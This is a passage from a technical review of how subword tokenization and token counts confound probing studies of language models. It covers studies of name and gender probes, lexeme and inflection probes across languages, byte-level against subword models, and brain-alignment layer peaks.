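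A second test makes it unlikely that the classifiers only counted tokens. An and colleagues found a gender direction in each model from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", none of them first names. They then gave the classifier only each name's position along that direction, a single number. Accuracy was 68–81%, and in three of the four models it roughly matched or exceeded accuracy with the full hidden state. Since the direction did not come from names, it cannot have been fitted to their token counts. A name's position along it also correlated strongly with the percentage of its bearers who are women, which would be hard to explain by token count alone.

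Nayeem and Rafiei studied whole and split names more directly. They paired 200 names that are single tokens in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 with 200 names that all three split into two or three tokens. The names in a pair belong to the same gender and ethnic group and are similar in length and in number of Florida voters. The prompt described an applicant's record and ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". At a middle layer, the researchers read off the probabilities of a few adjectives and computed

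S = Σ P(a) × w(a)

where P(a) is the probability of adjective a and w(a) its weight. For a fellowship application, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13.

On 100 pairs that played no part in choosing the layers and adjectives, whole names scored 0.131 higher than split ones on average. Almost all of this gap came from Qwen3-4B, where it was 0.366, compared with 0.026 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.001 in Ministral 3B. The gap also depended on where in the network it was measured. At the output, the average fellowship gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the gaps for hiring and for concern about a patient's health had reversed. A probe study of a single layer could therefore report an advantage for whole names that is absent from the model's output.

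Training frequency remains a problem here too, as Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge. Even if both names in a pair have equally many voters, the whole name may be far more common in the training text than the split one. The readout also comes after "seems", not at the last token of the name, and it measures a judgment about the person instead of a known property of the name. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a gender probe at the last token works less well for split names.

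### Facts about people, companies and films

Probes for facts about people and other entities face a similar problem, because popularity, name length and token count tend to be correlated. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) probed five models for facts such as a person's birthplace or a film's director, using the model's representation at the last token of the name. Each probe was scored by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on. For people, the average was 0.44 before the first layer and 0.69 at the best layer.

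No attention has run before the first layer, so much of the 0.44 must come from common answers and from hints in the name's last token, such as a surname ending that can suggest a person's country or language. Token count could be another hint, since a tokenizer that works best on English tends to split non-English names into more tokens.

Ravfogel and colleagues do not separate popularity from token count, and their list favors well-known entities. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a probe for nationality has these accuracies:

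| | Few tokens | Many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 90% | 85% |
| Obscure people | 60% | 55% |

Token count makes a five-point difference in each row. But if 80% of the people with few tokens are famous and only 20% of those with many tokens are, the averages are 84% for few tokens and 61% for many. A study that ignored fame would report a 23-point gap.

Ravfogel and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison in a side experiment, where they trained small one-layer models on sentences about these entities. With one token per word, a linear readout of the input vectors, averaged over the name, ranked the right answer first 71% of the time. In a similar experiment with one token per entity, it did so over 97% of the time. Popularity is unlikely to explain the gap, since the researchers generated the sentences from the same templates for every entity. But the answers also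 became single tokens in the second experiment, which may have made them easier to predict, and a one-layer model has little opportunity to combine a name's tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues leave the effect of tokenization to future work.

Kaplan and colleagues held popularity and length fixed when they tested split country names, but they measured the model's answers rather than what a probe could read. No study seems to have separated the effects of popularity, name length and token count at the last token of an entity's name.

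Such a study would need famous people whose names have many tokens and obscure people whose names have few. The second group poses a problem because short, common names often belong to many people. A probe might fail on an obscure John Smith because the name doesn't identify him.

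## Lexeme and inflection probes in six languages

When the last token of a split word is a grammatical ending, as in walk|ed, a probe for grammar might succeed while a probe for the word's identity fails. Li and Subramani trained probes on the last tokens of words in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. One probe predicts the lexeme, or dictionary word ("walk" for "walked"), and the other predicts the inflection, such as plural or past tense.

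The words come from treebanks, collections of sentences in which linguists have labeled the grammar of every word. For each language except English, Li and Subramani probed the same five multilingual models (four versions of Qwen2.5 and Google's mT5) and a small model called Goldfish trained only on that language.

### A reported collapse in Turkish

Li and Subramani report that lexeme accuracy falls with depth, most sharply in Turkish, where it drops from 0.95 to 0.25. Inflection accuracy in Turkish stays at around 0.8 to 0.9. Turkish adds strings of suffixes to a stem, and tokenizers are likely to split the resulting long words. Splitting could explain why the lexeme becomes hard to read while the inflection stays readable, but these accuracies alone don't establish that.

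The study's layer-by-layer figures for linear probes show no such collapse. Depth here is the percentage of the model's layers that have run.

| Turkish accuracy (%) at depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexeme, Goldfish | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 92.1 | 61.4 |
| Lexeme, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 95.9 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Lexeme, mT5 | 79.2 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
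| Inflection, Goldfish | 90.7 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| Inflection, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.9 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| Inflection, mT5 | 91.3 | 97.2 | 93.1 | 90.8 | 88.4 |

Linear probes on the last layer predict the lexeme with an average accuracy of 75% for Turkish across the six models, compared with 73% for Chinese and 59% to 64% for French, Russian and German.

Only the study's second type of probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, comes near 0.25, ending at 23% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But this probe did badly on Turkish even at 0% depth in the Goldfish model, where it reached 60% while the linear probe reached 98% from the same vectors. The vectors contained the information, so the low figure is due more to the probe and its small training set than to the language model.

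Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random labels. With linear probes, it ranges from −0.04 to 0.14 for Turkish lexemes and from 0.07 to 0.50, mostly above 0.3, for Turkish inflection. At 25% depth in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lexeme probe scored 96% on both the real and the random labels. A probe can only guess the random label of a word form that wasn't in its training set, so nearly all the test words must have been forms from that set. The 96% on real labels therefore shows that the hidden state identifies the word form, but not that the model groups the forms of one lexeme together.

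### What else differs between the languages

Even a real gap between Turkish and the other languages would have many possible causes. The table shows how unequal the six datasets are.

| | Words | Lexemes | Word forms | Inflection labels | Lexeme test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54,816 | 7,848 | 11,720 | 8 | 3,057 |
| Chinese | 44,166 | 11,184 | 11,237 | 4 | 1,943 |
| German | 84,710 | 24,140 | 31,890 | 9 | 2,075 |
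| French | 115,847 | 13,804 | 24,485 | 6 | 2,275 |
| Russian | 193,320 | 20,943 | 59,830 | 8 | 1,594 |
| Turkish | 20,881 | 3,776 | 11,680 | 7 | 391 |

The Turkish treebank is about a ninth the size of the Russian one. With 391 test items, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Li and Subramani found that rare lexemes and rare inflections caused most of the errors, and that Turkish was the most sensitive to frequency.

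The labels are not equivalent across languages either. Chinese hardly inflects its words, and only three of the roughly 6,300 Chinese test words for inflection are plural. The remaining labels (singular, base form, positive) amount to noun, verb and adjective, so the Chinese "inflection" probe is in effect a part-of-speech probe. Almost every Chinese lexeme has a single form, so the lexeme task is nearly the same as memorizing word forms, and its selectivity is close to zero at every depth.

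The models and their training data also differ across languages. Each Goldfish model was trained on text in a different language, the multilingual models were trained on unequal amounts of each language, and the English averages include many models that Li and Subramani did not test on the other five languages.

To attribute a gap to splitting, we would at least need to know how much splitting there was. Li and Subramani give tokens per word only for English, where the average ranges from 1.03 for DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to 1.52 for GPT-2. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 both average 1.43. (The accompanying text has it the wrong way round, with BERT and DeBERTa splitting more than GPT-2 and Qwen.)

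In English, lexeme accuracy can fall steeply with depth even when a model splits almost no words. DeBERTa splits only 2% of the words, but its accuracy drops from 91% to 31%, the largest fall of any model with a linear probe. Pythia splits 39% and drops from 98% to 77%. A decline with depth is therefore not in itself a sign of splitting, though the two models also differ in many other ways, including the direction of attention.

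### What the last piece reveals before any layer has run

At 0% depth, the lexeme accuracies of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models agree to within 0.1 points in all five languages other than English. The two models have different embedding tables but the same tokenizer, so this agreement is consistent with a probe that has only the last token to use. Accuracy at 0% depth therefore measures how well the probe can predict from that token alone.

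Goldfish is a good comparison at this depth because its whole vocabulary is for one language, so it should keep more words as single tokens. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in percent.

| | Lexeme: Goldfish, 0% | Lexeme: Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0% | Lexeme: Qwen2.5-1.5B, 25% | Inflection: Goldfish, 0% | Inflection: Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0% | Inflection: Qwen2.5-1.5B, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97 | 88 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 95 |
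| French | 89 | 54 | 85 | 92 | 79 | 95 |
| German | 89 | 48 | 87 | 91 | 74 | 93 |
| Russian | 90 | 32 | 90 | 93 | 85 | 97 |
| Turkish | 98 | 53 | 96 | 91 | 72 | 87 |

In Russian, Qwen's lexeme accuracy starts 58 points below Goldfish's and its inflection accuracy only eight points below. The other European languages and Turkish show the same tendency, but part of the contrast comes from guessing. A probe that always answers "singular" gets 44% of the Turkish inflection items right, whereas no single guess would get far among hundreds of lexemes. A fairer measure is the share of the accuracy above guessing that Qwen lacks:

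share lost = (Goldfish − Qwen) / (Goldfish − guessing)

For Turkish inflection this is (90.7 − 71.9) / (90.7 − 43.9), or 40%, compared with 46% for Turkish lexemes. The shares for inflection and lexeme are 30% and 39% in French, 33% and 46% in German, and 17% and 65% in Russian. So the last piece preserves inflection better than the lexeme in all four languages, but the difference is large only in Russian.

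The deficit is also temporary. A quarter of the way through Qwen's layers, lexeme accuracy is within four points of Goldfish's starting level in all four languages. As in the experiments with artificially split words, the signal appears in later layers but is not clearly weaker there.

### Do the patterns hold across tokenizers?

Li and Subramani conclude that the separation between lexeme and inflection is robust to the choice of tokenizer. They cite the Chinese results as evidence, but these are an easy test. The six models use only three tokenizers, and the last piece of a word in Qwen's tokenization is enough to identify 88% of Chinese lexemes without attention.

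The claim also fits the other languages from 25% depth onward, since lexeme accuracy declines while inflection accuracy changes little. It fails in the early layers, where Russian lexeme accuracy falls from 90% to 85% in Goldfish but rises from 32% to 90% in Qwen between 0% and 25% depth. The study also did not compare split with unsplit words within one model, so agreement between overall averages could hide a difference between the two groups.

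A separate test with word analogies did find an effect of tokenization. Li and Subramani took the vectors for "king", "man" and "woman" from the lookup table, computed king − man + woman, and ranked all vocabulary words by similarity to the result, with "queen" ideally ranking first. They did this with whole-word vectors and again with vectors combined from a word's pieces. Whole words gave markedly better ranks than averaged pieces in every model.

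They infer that models store such regularities mainly in whole-word vectors. This is reasonable for the lookup table, but the test covers only the vectors before the first layer, so it can't show whether split words are still at a disadvantage in later layers. Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces is also a poor substitute for detokenization, because it ignores the order of the pieces and gives a meaningless fragment as much weight as a stem.

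### Endings and stems

The Turkish word *evlerimizde*, "in our houses", consists of *ev* (house), *ler* (plural), *imiz* (our) and *de* (in). If a tokenizer split the word at those boundaries, a probe could read the case from the last piece, but not the plural or the noun. The effect of splitting should therefore depend on the attribute and on which suffix carries it. One detail in Li and Subramani's results suggests this. Averaged over Qwen2.5-1.5B's layers, the linear probe recognized 93% of Turkish past-tense verbs, which have a tense suffix, but only 72% of adjectives in their basic form, which have no ending to identify them. The gap was smaller for Goldfish (96% and 88%).

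In a broader test, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (*Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, 2021) trained small classifiers on either the first or the last token of each word in nine languages, using two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The languages did not include Turkish, but they did include Finnish, which also strings suffixes together. For the morphological tasks, no word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifiers could not succeed by memorizing words. Both models have two-way attention, so the first and last tokens should do equally well if every position comes to represent the whole word.

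The table shows accuracy on morphology and part of speech, and the score for recognizing names of people, places and organizations, all from the sixth of mBERT's twelve layers.

| Task | Language | First token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case of nouns | Finnish | 33.0 | 90.7 |
| Case of nouns | German | 63.2 | 77.7 |
| Case of nouns | Arabic | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Gender of adjectives | Czech | 41.5 | 77.1 |
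| Form of verbs | English | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| Part of speech | Korean | 84.8 | 93.6 |
| Part of speech | Finnish | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Part of speech | English | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Named entities | Korean | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Named entities | Finnish | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Named entities | English | 91.0 | 90.7 |

For morphology, probes did better on a word's last token than on its first nearly everywhere, often by a wide margin. The exception was Arabic case, perhaps because modern Arabic often drops the case ending and the first token is closer to a preceding preposition. For part of speech, the choice of token mattered little except in Korean, where verb endings and the particles attached to nouns probably make the last token more informative. For named entities, which suffixes do not usually mark, the last token was slightly worse than the first in all nine languages and both models, by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

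These results fit the suffix explanation and show that fertility, the number of tokens per word, can be a poor predictor of accuracy. mBERT splits 67% of Finnish words and 31% of German ones, yet probing the last token gave 91% accuracy on twelve Finnish cases and only 78% on four German ones. A Finnish noun carries its case in its own ending, while German mostly marks case on the article before the noun. Comparing the two languages only by tokens per word would suggest that splitting improves accuracy.

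In the lowest layers, probes for Finnish case were up to eight times as accurate on a word's last token as on its first, and the gap narrowed in higher layers. Information about the ending therefore seems to start at the last token and spread. Other tokens may still contribute. When Ács and colleagues let the probe learn how much weight to give each token, the last one received the most weight in over 80% of words, but accuracy on Finnish case rose from 90.7% to 93.9%. With about 200 test words per task, that gain could be due to chance.

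*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023), a later project with the same lead author, extended the comparison to 247 morphological tasks in 42 languages. Probes were more accurate on the last token than on the first in 98% of the tasks. The probed words averaged 3.1 tokens in mBERT, compared with 1.9 for all words in the same sentences, because words with grammatical endings tend to be long. Probes can therefore be accurate on morphology even when words are heavily split. Hiding the neighboring words hardly affected accuracy on case in the Uralic languages, the family that includes Finnish, so the probes must have read case from the word itself.

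A simple network trained from scratch on single letters also did better from a word's last letter than from its first in 82% of the tasks. Much of the last token's advantage therefore comes from the position of inflections in the dataset's languages, which are largely European and tend to use suffixes. In a language such as Swahili, which marks much of its grammar with prefixes, a probe on the last token could miss an inflection until attention has brought the information there.

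None of these tasks requires the probe to predict the stem. The evidence that the last piece identifies lexemes poorly comes mainly from Li and Subramani's figures at 0% depth.

### Subwords against bytes

All the comparisons between languages so far mix the effects of tokenization with those of grammar and training data. Google's mT5 and ByT5 allow a comparison within a single language. Google trained both on the same text in about 100 languages with the same objective, but mT5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 subword tokens, while ByT5 takes single bytes as input. The match is not exact, because ByT5's encoder, the part that processes the input, has three times as many layers as its decoder.

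In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, Dang, Raviv and Galke probed both models for number, tense, gender and case, with 43 tasks in 17 languages. They read the last token of each word, which for ByT5 is the last byte. In both models, this scored six to seven points higher than averaging all of the word's tokens. The table shows final-layer accuracy in percent.

| Language | mT5 | ByT5 |
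|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| Spanish | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Basque | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| Estonian | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| Turkish | 94.8 | 83.7 |
| Urdu | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Hindi | 67.8 | 87.5 |
| Russian | 61.3 | 57.4 |
| All 17 languages | 82.6 | 82.9 |

mT5 and ByT5 have almost equal overall averages, though ByT5 splits words into far more tokens. But some of the underlying results look faulty. On Hindi case, which has two options, mT5 scored 13%, so reversing every answer would have given 87%. On tasks with three options, mT5 scored 8% for Russian gender and ByT5 scored 10% for Russian tense. ByT5's task scores also do not quite average to its score for each language.

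ByT5's advantage in Hindi comes entirely from that one task, and mT5 was four to five points better on Hindi gender and number. In seven of the 43 tasks, one of the models scored worse than random guessing. Without those seven, mT5 leads by about 2.5 points on average. The two models are within five points in 30 of the 43 tasks, which is close to a tie because Dang and colleagues ran each experiment once, on 200 test words.

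The models differ more clearly across layers. At the input layer, ByT5 does worse than mT5, as expected when the last token is a single byte. Its accuracy then rises considerably in every language and task, while mT5's rises less. After that, accuracy changes little in English, Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese, Hebrew and Basque, but in the other languages it tends to peak in the middle layers and decline slightly. In an earlier version, Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) concluded that ByT5 captures morphology later and needs more layers to catch up. In the published version, ByT5 catches up in the first layer after the input, so the delay is short.

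Turkish is a notable exception to the near tie. mT5 reached 96% on Turkish case and ByT5 only 73%, while the gap on number was five points. The suffix explanation may account for this. *Evde* ("in the house") and *eve* ("to the house") have different case endings but the same last letter, so the last byte alone can't distinguish them, but the whole suffix can. If that is the reason, ByT5 should also struggle with Basque and Estonian, which mark case with suffixes too and distinguish more cases than Turkish. But in those languages the two models differ by only about one point.

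## Adjusting for fertility when Chinese peaks at a later layer

Researchers can separate the effect of fertility from those of grammar and training data by adding fertility to a regression and seeing how much of the difference between languages disappears. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* for the layer at which a model's hidden states best predict brain activity. That layer was later for Chinese than for English, and they estimated that fertility accounts for about 60% of the difference.

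### Predicting brain scans from hidden states

The brain data came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in an fMRI scanner. Of these, 49 listened in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. Guo and colleagues ran the text through seven language models and took a hidden state for each word at each layer. In left-to-right models, they used the hidden state of the word's last token. In models with two-way attention, including XLM-R, they averaged the hidden states of all the word's tokens.

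They compressed each hidden state to 100 numbers, spread the values over time to imitate the slow response of blood flow, and sampled the result every two seconds to match the scans. For each small volume of the brain, called a voxel, they then fitted

ŷ = Xβ

where X holds the compressed hidden states, β the weights and ŷ the predicted activity. A penalty kept the weights small, as in Li and Subramani's probes. The score for a layer is the correlation between predicted and measured activity in a part of the recording that played no role in the fitting. Guo and colleagues divided it by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that such noisy data allow.

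This is a linear readout, like a probe, but it predicts brain activity rather than an attribute of a word, and a two-second scan covers several words. We therefore can't infer from the best layer at which layer any particular property, such as number or tense, becomes decodable.

In XLM-R, which has 24 layers, the score peaked at layer 15 for English and French and at layer 18 for Chinese. Its scores were nearly equal in the three languages, at 0.83 of the noise ceiling for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for French.

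### From 1.8 layers to 0.7

XLM-R's tokenizer produces 1.4 tokens per word for the English text, 1.5 for the French and 2.4 for the Chinese. In simplified form, the regression that adjusts for this is

peak layer = a + b × Chinese + g × ln(fertility) + participant effect

where "Chinese" is 1 for Chinese and 0 for the other languages. Without the fertility term, b is the average delay for Chinese, which Guo and colleagues estimated at 1.8 layers. With the term included, b is the delay that would remain if Chinese had the same fertility as the other languages, and it fell to 0.7 layers. The reduction is (1.8 − 0.7) / 1.8, or 61%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 76%. The remaining 0.7 layers were still statistically significant.

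Taking the logarithm means that going from one token to two has the same effect as going from two to four. With XLM-R's fertilities, ln(2.4) − ln(1.4) is 0.54, so a reduction of 1.1 layers implies a g of about 2, or 1.4 layers for each doubling of fertility. This conversion is rough because the 1.8 layers, probably an average over several models, do not match XLM-R's own delay of three.

Guo and colleagues call the 60% an upper bound because fertility is correlated with information density, the amount of information that a word carries. If denser words also take more layers to process, density accounts for some of the 1.1 layers, but a regression without a density term attributes all of them to fertility. But calling 60% an upper bound assumes that everything left out of the regression inflates the estimate. An omitted factor that moves the Chinese peak earlier would make 60% an underestimate.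 The estimate also has sampling error, and its interval extends to 76%.

### What three languages can identify

With a single tokenizer, fertility takes only three values, one for each language. If the regression had a separate term for every language, the data could not determine g, because language would already determine fertility. The regression above has a term only for Chinese, so g has to come from comparing English with French.

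For XLM-R, that comparison does not support the adjustment. French has slightly higher fertility than English but the same peak layer, so g would be zero and the whole Chinese delay would remain. The estimate of g would also be very unstable, because on the log scale the fertility gap between English and Chinese is nearly eight times the gap between English and French. An error of half a layer in the French peak would change the predicted Chinese delay by almost four layers, and Guo and colleagues give the peaks a margin of about one layer.

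The drop from 1.8 to 0.7 therefore seems to depend on differences between models with different tokenizers. The table shows three of these models. A positive delay means Chinese peaked later than English.

| Model | English fertility | Chinese fertility | Delay for Chinese (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1.3 | 3.8 | +2.1 |
| XLM-R | 1.4 | 2.4 | +3.0 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 1.4 | 1.6 | −1.7 |

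Baichuan2, a Chinese model, has the same architecture and size as LLaMA-2, but its tokenizer splits Chinese much less. Chinese peaks 1.7 layers earlier than English in Baichuan2, which Guo and colleagues take as support for the idea that tokenization affects where Chinese peaks. But Baichuan2 still splits Chinese slightly more than English, so fertility alone would predict a small delay for Chinese. XLM-R has a longer delay than LLaMA-2 even though it splits Chinese less, but the two models differ in many other ways.

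Training data could explain the contrast between the two matched models just as well. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English and about 55% of Baichuan2's was Chinese, and each model peaks earlier in its main language. Each also predicts brain activity best in that language. Baichuan2 scored 0.85 for Chinese and 0.59 for English, while LLaMA-2 scored 0.50 for Chinese and 0.85 for English.

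Guo and colleagues argue that training data alone doesn't explain the later peak for Chinese, because mBERT also peaks later for Chinese and has a similar share of Chinese training text to XLM-R (about 8% and 9%). This argument is weak because, if a small share of Chinese text causes the delay, it should occur in both models.

They calculate that a regression on *k* languages that includes an intercept, the share of training data and fertility leaves about *k* − 3 degrees of freedom for anything else, which is zero with three languages. They estimate that separating such factors would take at least ten languages. More participants would not help. Each language was also recorded at a different institution, so differences between scanners or groups of listeners could contribute to the delay.

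### Correlations over more languages

Studies of model performance cover many more languages, but those described below don't measure the layer at which a signal appears. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. For each combination of ten models and five school subjects, they fitted a line predicting accuracy in each language from that language's fertility. All 50 slopes were negative; 24 were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correction for multiple tests.

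The steepest slope was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics:

accuracy = 0.953 − 0.185 × fertility

This line predicts 68% for a language with 1.5 tokens per word and 40% for one with three. At the other extreme, DeepSeek R1's line on global facts was nearly flat, with a slope of −0.002.

All 50 slopes are negative, but they are not independent. They come from the same languages, and languages that one tokenizer splits heavily tend to be split heavily by others. If a few of these languages have little training data, they will pull down every line. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate fertility from the availability of training data.

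*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to as many as 275 languages. It tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each test item had an English text, its translation and an altered English version, for example with "believes" changed to "doesn't believe". A model passed if it placed the translation closer to the original than to the altered version.

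For each language, they compared average accuracy with the median number of tokens that XLM-R's tokenizer produces per text. The texts are translations of one another, so token counts can be compared across languages without defining a word. The rank correlations were −0.52, −0.79 and −0.71 on collections covering 61, 200 and 275 languages. On the two larger collections, they also compared accuracy with the amount of text a language has in CC-100, a web corpus used as a proxy for the models' training data. Those correlations were 0.77 and 0.73, about as strong as those for token count.

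Two strong correlations do not tell us which factor matters. The partial correlation between token count and accuracy, with data size held constant, is

r = (r_ta − r_da × r_td) / √((1 − r_da²)(1 − r_td²))

where t is token count, a accuracy and d data size. Take −0.79 for r_ta and 0.77 for r_da, as on the 200-language collection. If token count and data size correlate at −0.5, the partial correlation is −0.73, but if they correlate at −0.9, it is only about −0.35. These are illustrations, because CC-100 does not cover all 200 languages. Even a clear remainder would not settle the matter, since CC-100 only approximates what the models were trained on, and token count may pick up differences in training data that it misses.

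The same problem appears at a much smaller scale in Romansh, a language of Switzerland with about 60,000 speakers. Across its six written varieties, token count and accuracy correlated at −0.99. But accuracy also fell roughly in line with the number of speakers, and varieties with fewer speakers probably have less text online.

*LAMB* (McCarthy, 2026) compared 12 tokenizers on Latin alone, so differences in grammar between languages could not affect the results. Fertility correlated at −0.94 with accuracy in tagging parts of speech, −0.93 with scores for tagging grammatical features such as case, and −0.80 with scores for recognizing names. McCarthy trained the models further on each task, so these scores do not measure how well a probe can decode the same properties from fixed hidden states.

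The correlations are striking, but Latin training data again follows the same order. On parts of speech, the five best models were all built for Latin, the next four were multilingual and the last six were English. A model built for Latin has both a tokenizer suited to Latin and far more Latin training text, and McCarthy notes that the overlap between training corpora complicates the interpretation. The trend also has exceptions. LAMB, McCarthy's own model, led on 16 of 17 subtasks, and the cased version of BERT split names the most, at over three tokens each, but still recognized them better than the smaller ModernBERT.

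The correlation can disappear when training data is the same for every tokenizer. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, compared 29 tokenizers this way and found no significant correlation between fertility and how well the models predicted text in their training languages (0.22, where positive means higher fertility goes with worse prediction). Fertility was also unrelated to scores on grammar tests. Across 215 languages, most of them absent from training, higher fertility went with better prediction (−0.57).

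Results for parsing, the task of working out which words in a sentence depend on which, are also mixed. Rust and colleagues found a strong negative correlation with fertility. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) reports only a slight downward trend, and none in models without positional encodings.

### Tokenization or training data

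In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) tested the two explanations against each other. They compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which string together suffixes with one function each, with fusional languages such as English, in which one ending often combines several functions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Across 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, perplexity was higher for agglutinative languages even when the models had seen the same number of tokens.

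Tokenization explained little of this gap. In 63 languages with translated texts, agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens on average for the same content, but the number of tokens was not significantly related to perplexity. Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses the vocabulary, explained 3% of the variance in perplexity, compared with 10% for language type. The position of the splits did not explain the gap either. Tokenizers placed a boundary between stem and suffix more often in agglutinative languages (66% against 53%), and this rate was unrelated to perplexity.

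Arnett and Bergen then examined the amount of training data. The same content takes up more bytes in some languages than in others, partly because of their scripts. Arnett and Bergen call the ratio of a language's byte count to that of English its byte premium, so a language with a premium of 3 needs 30 megabytes of text to match 10 megabytes of English. The developers of the Goldfish models had scaled their training data by this ratio. In those models, average perplexity was 144 for agglutinative languages and 133 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen conclude that differences in dataset size, rather than grammar, explain the gap.

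In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute this because the tests differed in much more than the amount of data.

| | Splits at word parts | Token counts and entropy | Data size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages reported | 22 | 63 | 154 |
| Vocabulary size | 32,000 | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| Text used to train each tokenizer | 10,000 lines | 10,000 lines | 100 megabytes |

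Only three languages appear in all three tests. The gap may have shrunk because of the larger vocabularies, the better-trained tokenizers or the different selection of languages. Poelman and colleagues add that a p-value of 0.077 is weak evidence that no gap exists. They also object to comparing perplexities between languages at all, because each model predicts a different text in different units.

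Arnett and Bergen's figures give another reason for doubt. The earlier models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, and agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content, so the models for agglutinative languages were trained on only about 3% less content than those for fusional languages. It is hard to see how correcting such a small shortfall could close the gap.

The tests that found only a weak link between token count and perplexity gave each model a tokenizer trained on its own language. They therefore excluded the most extreme splitting, which occurs when a shared vocabulary has few tokens for a language, so the link could be stronger for Amharic in a multilingual model. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, not what a probe can read at a word's last token.

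Poelman and colleagues propose isolating the effect of data size by training two models for each language with the same tokenizer, architecture and test text. One would receive a fixed amount of data and the other that amount multiplied by the byte premium. To isolate the effect of splitting, the two models would instead need the same data and different tokenizers.

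## Bilingual models that differ only in their tokenizer

Rust and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2020 for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish. For each language, they trained two BERT models on the same Wikipedia text, one with a tokenizer made for that language and one with mBERT's tokenizer, which serves 104 languages. They also froze mBERT's layers and retrained only its input vectors, once with each tokenizer. The language's own tokenizer gave the better result in 38 of 48 combinations of model, language and task.

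The benefit of a language-specific tokenizer depended on the task. Among the models trained from scratch, those with the language's own tokenizer answered 67.3% of questions exactly right on average, compared with 64.1% for those with mBERT's. For part-of-speech tagging, the averages were 96.2% and 96.1%. But Rust and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's weights on each task before testing, which can improve representations on which a probe would have scored poorly, and their scores don't measure individual layers. Vocabulary size also varied, from about 30,500 entries for the Indonesian tokenizer to about 120,000 for mBERT's.

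### Seven tokenizers of the same size

In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) kept the vocabulary at about 65,000 entries and varied only how many languages shared it. They trained one tokenizer on text in 419 languages, one on 20 and one on the study's five languages (English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese). Four more each covered only English and one of the other languages. When fewer languages share the vocabulary, more of it is left for German or Arabic, so words in those languages need fewer tokens.

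With these tokenizers, they trained 39 left-to-right models with 16 layers and about a billion parameters each. Sixteen are bilingual, one for each language paired with English under each of the four conditions. Each bilingual model was trained on 30 billion tokens, half of them English. The other 23 are monolingual baselines. All the models had the same architecture, training recipe and source of text, so a consistent difference between the conditions should come from the tokenizer.

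### MEXA, a measure of sentence alignment

To measure how similarly a model represents a sentence and its translation, von Rad and colleagues used a score from Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*. It starts from n sentences and their translations. At layer l, c_ij(l) is the cosine similarity between sentence i in one language and sentence j in the other. The score is

μ(l) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ c_ii(l) > max over j ≠ i of { c_ij(l), c_ji(l) } ]

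where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence counts only if it is more similar to its own translation than to any other sentence in the other language, and the same holds in the opposite direction. Here is an invented example with three sentences.

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| German 2 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
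| German 3 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Sentences 1 and 3 count, but sentence 2 does not, because the second German sentence is closer to the third English one (0.91) than to its own translation (0.88). The score is therefore 2/3. Kargaran and colleagues rank the similarities instead of averaging them because, in some languages, unrelated sentences are about as similar as translations. With 100 sentences and random similarities, the probability of scoring 0.05 or more is only 0.00016.

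The vector for a sentence of T tokens is a weighted average of its hidden states, in which token t has the weight

w_t = t / (1 + 2 + … + T)

MEXA weights the tokens of a four-token sentence 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count for more because their representations can draw on more of the sentence. MEXA therefore uses every position, unlike a probe that reads only a word's last token. A word split into four tokens gets roughly four times the weight of an unsplit neighbor, so a tokenizer can change the score through the weighting alone.

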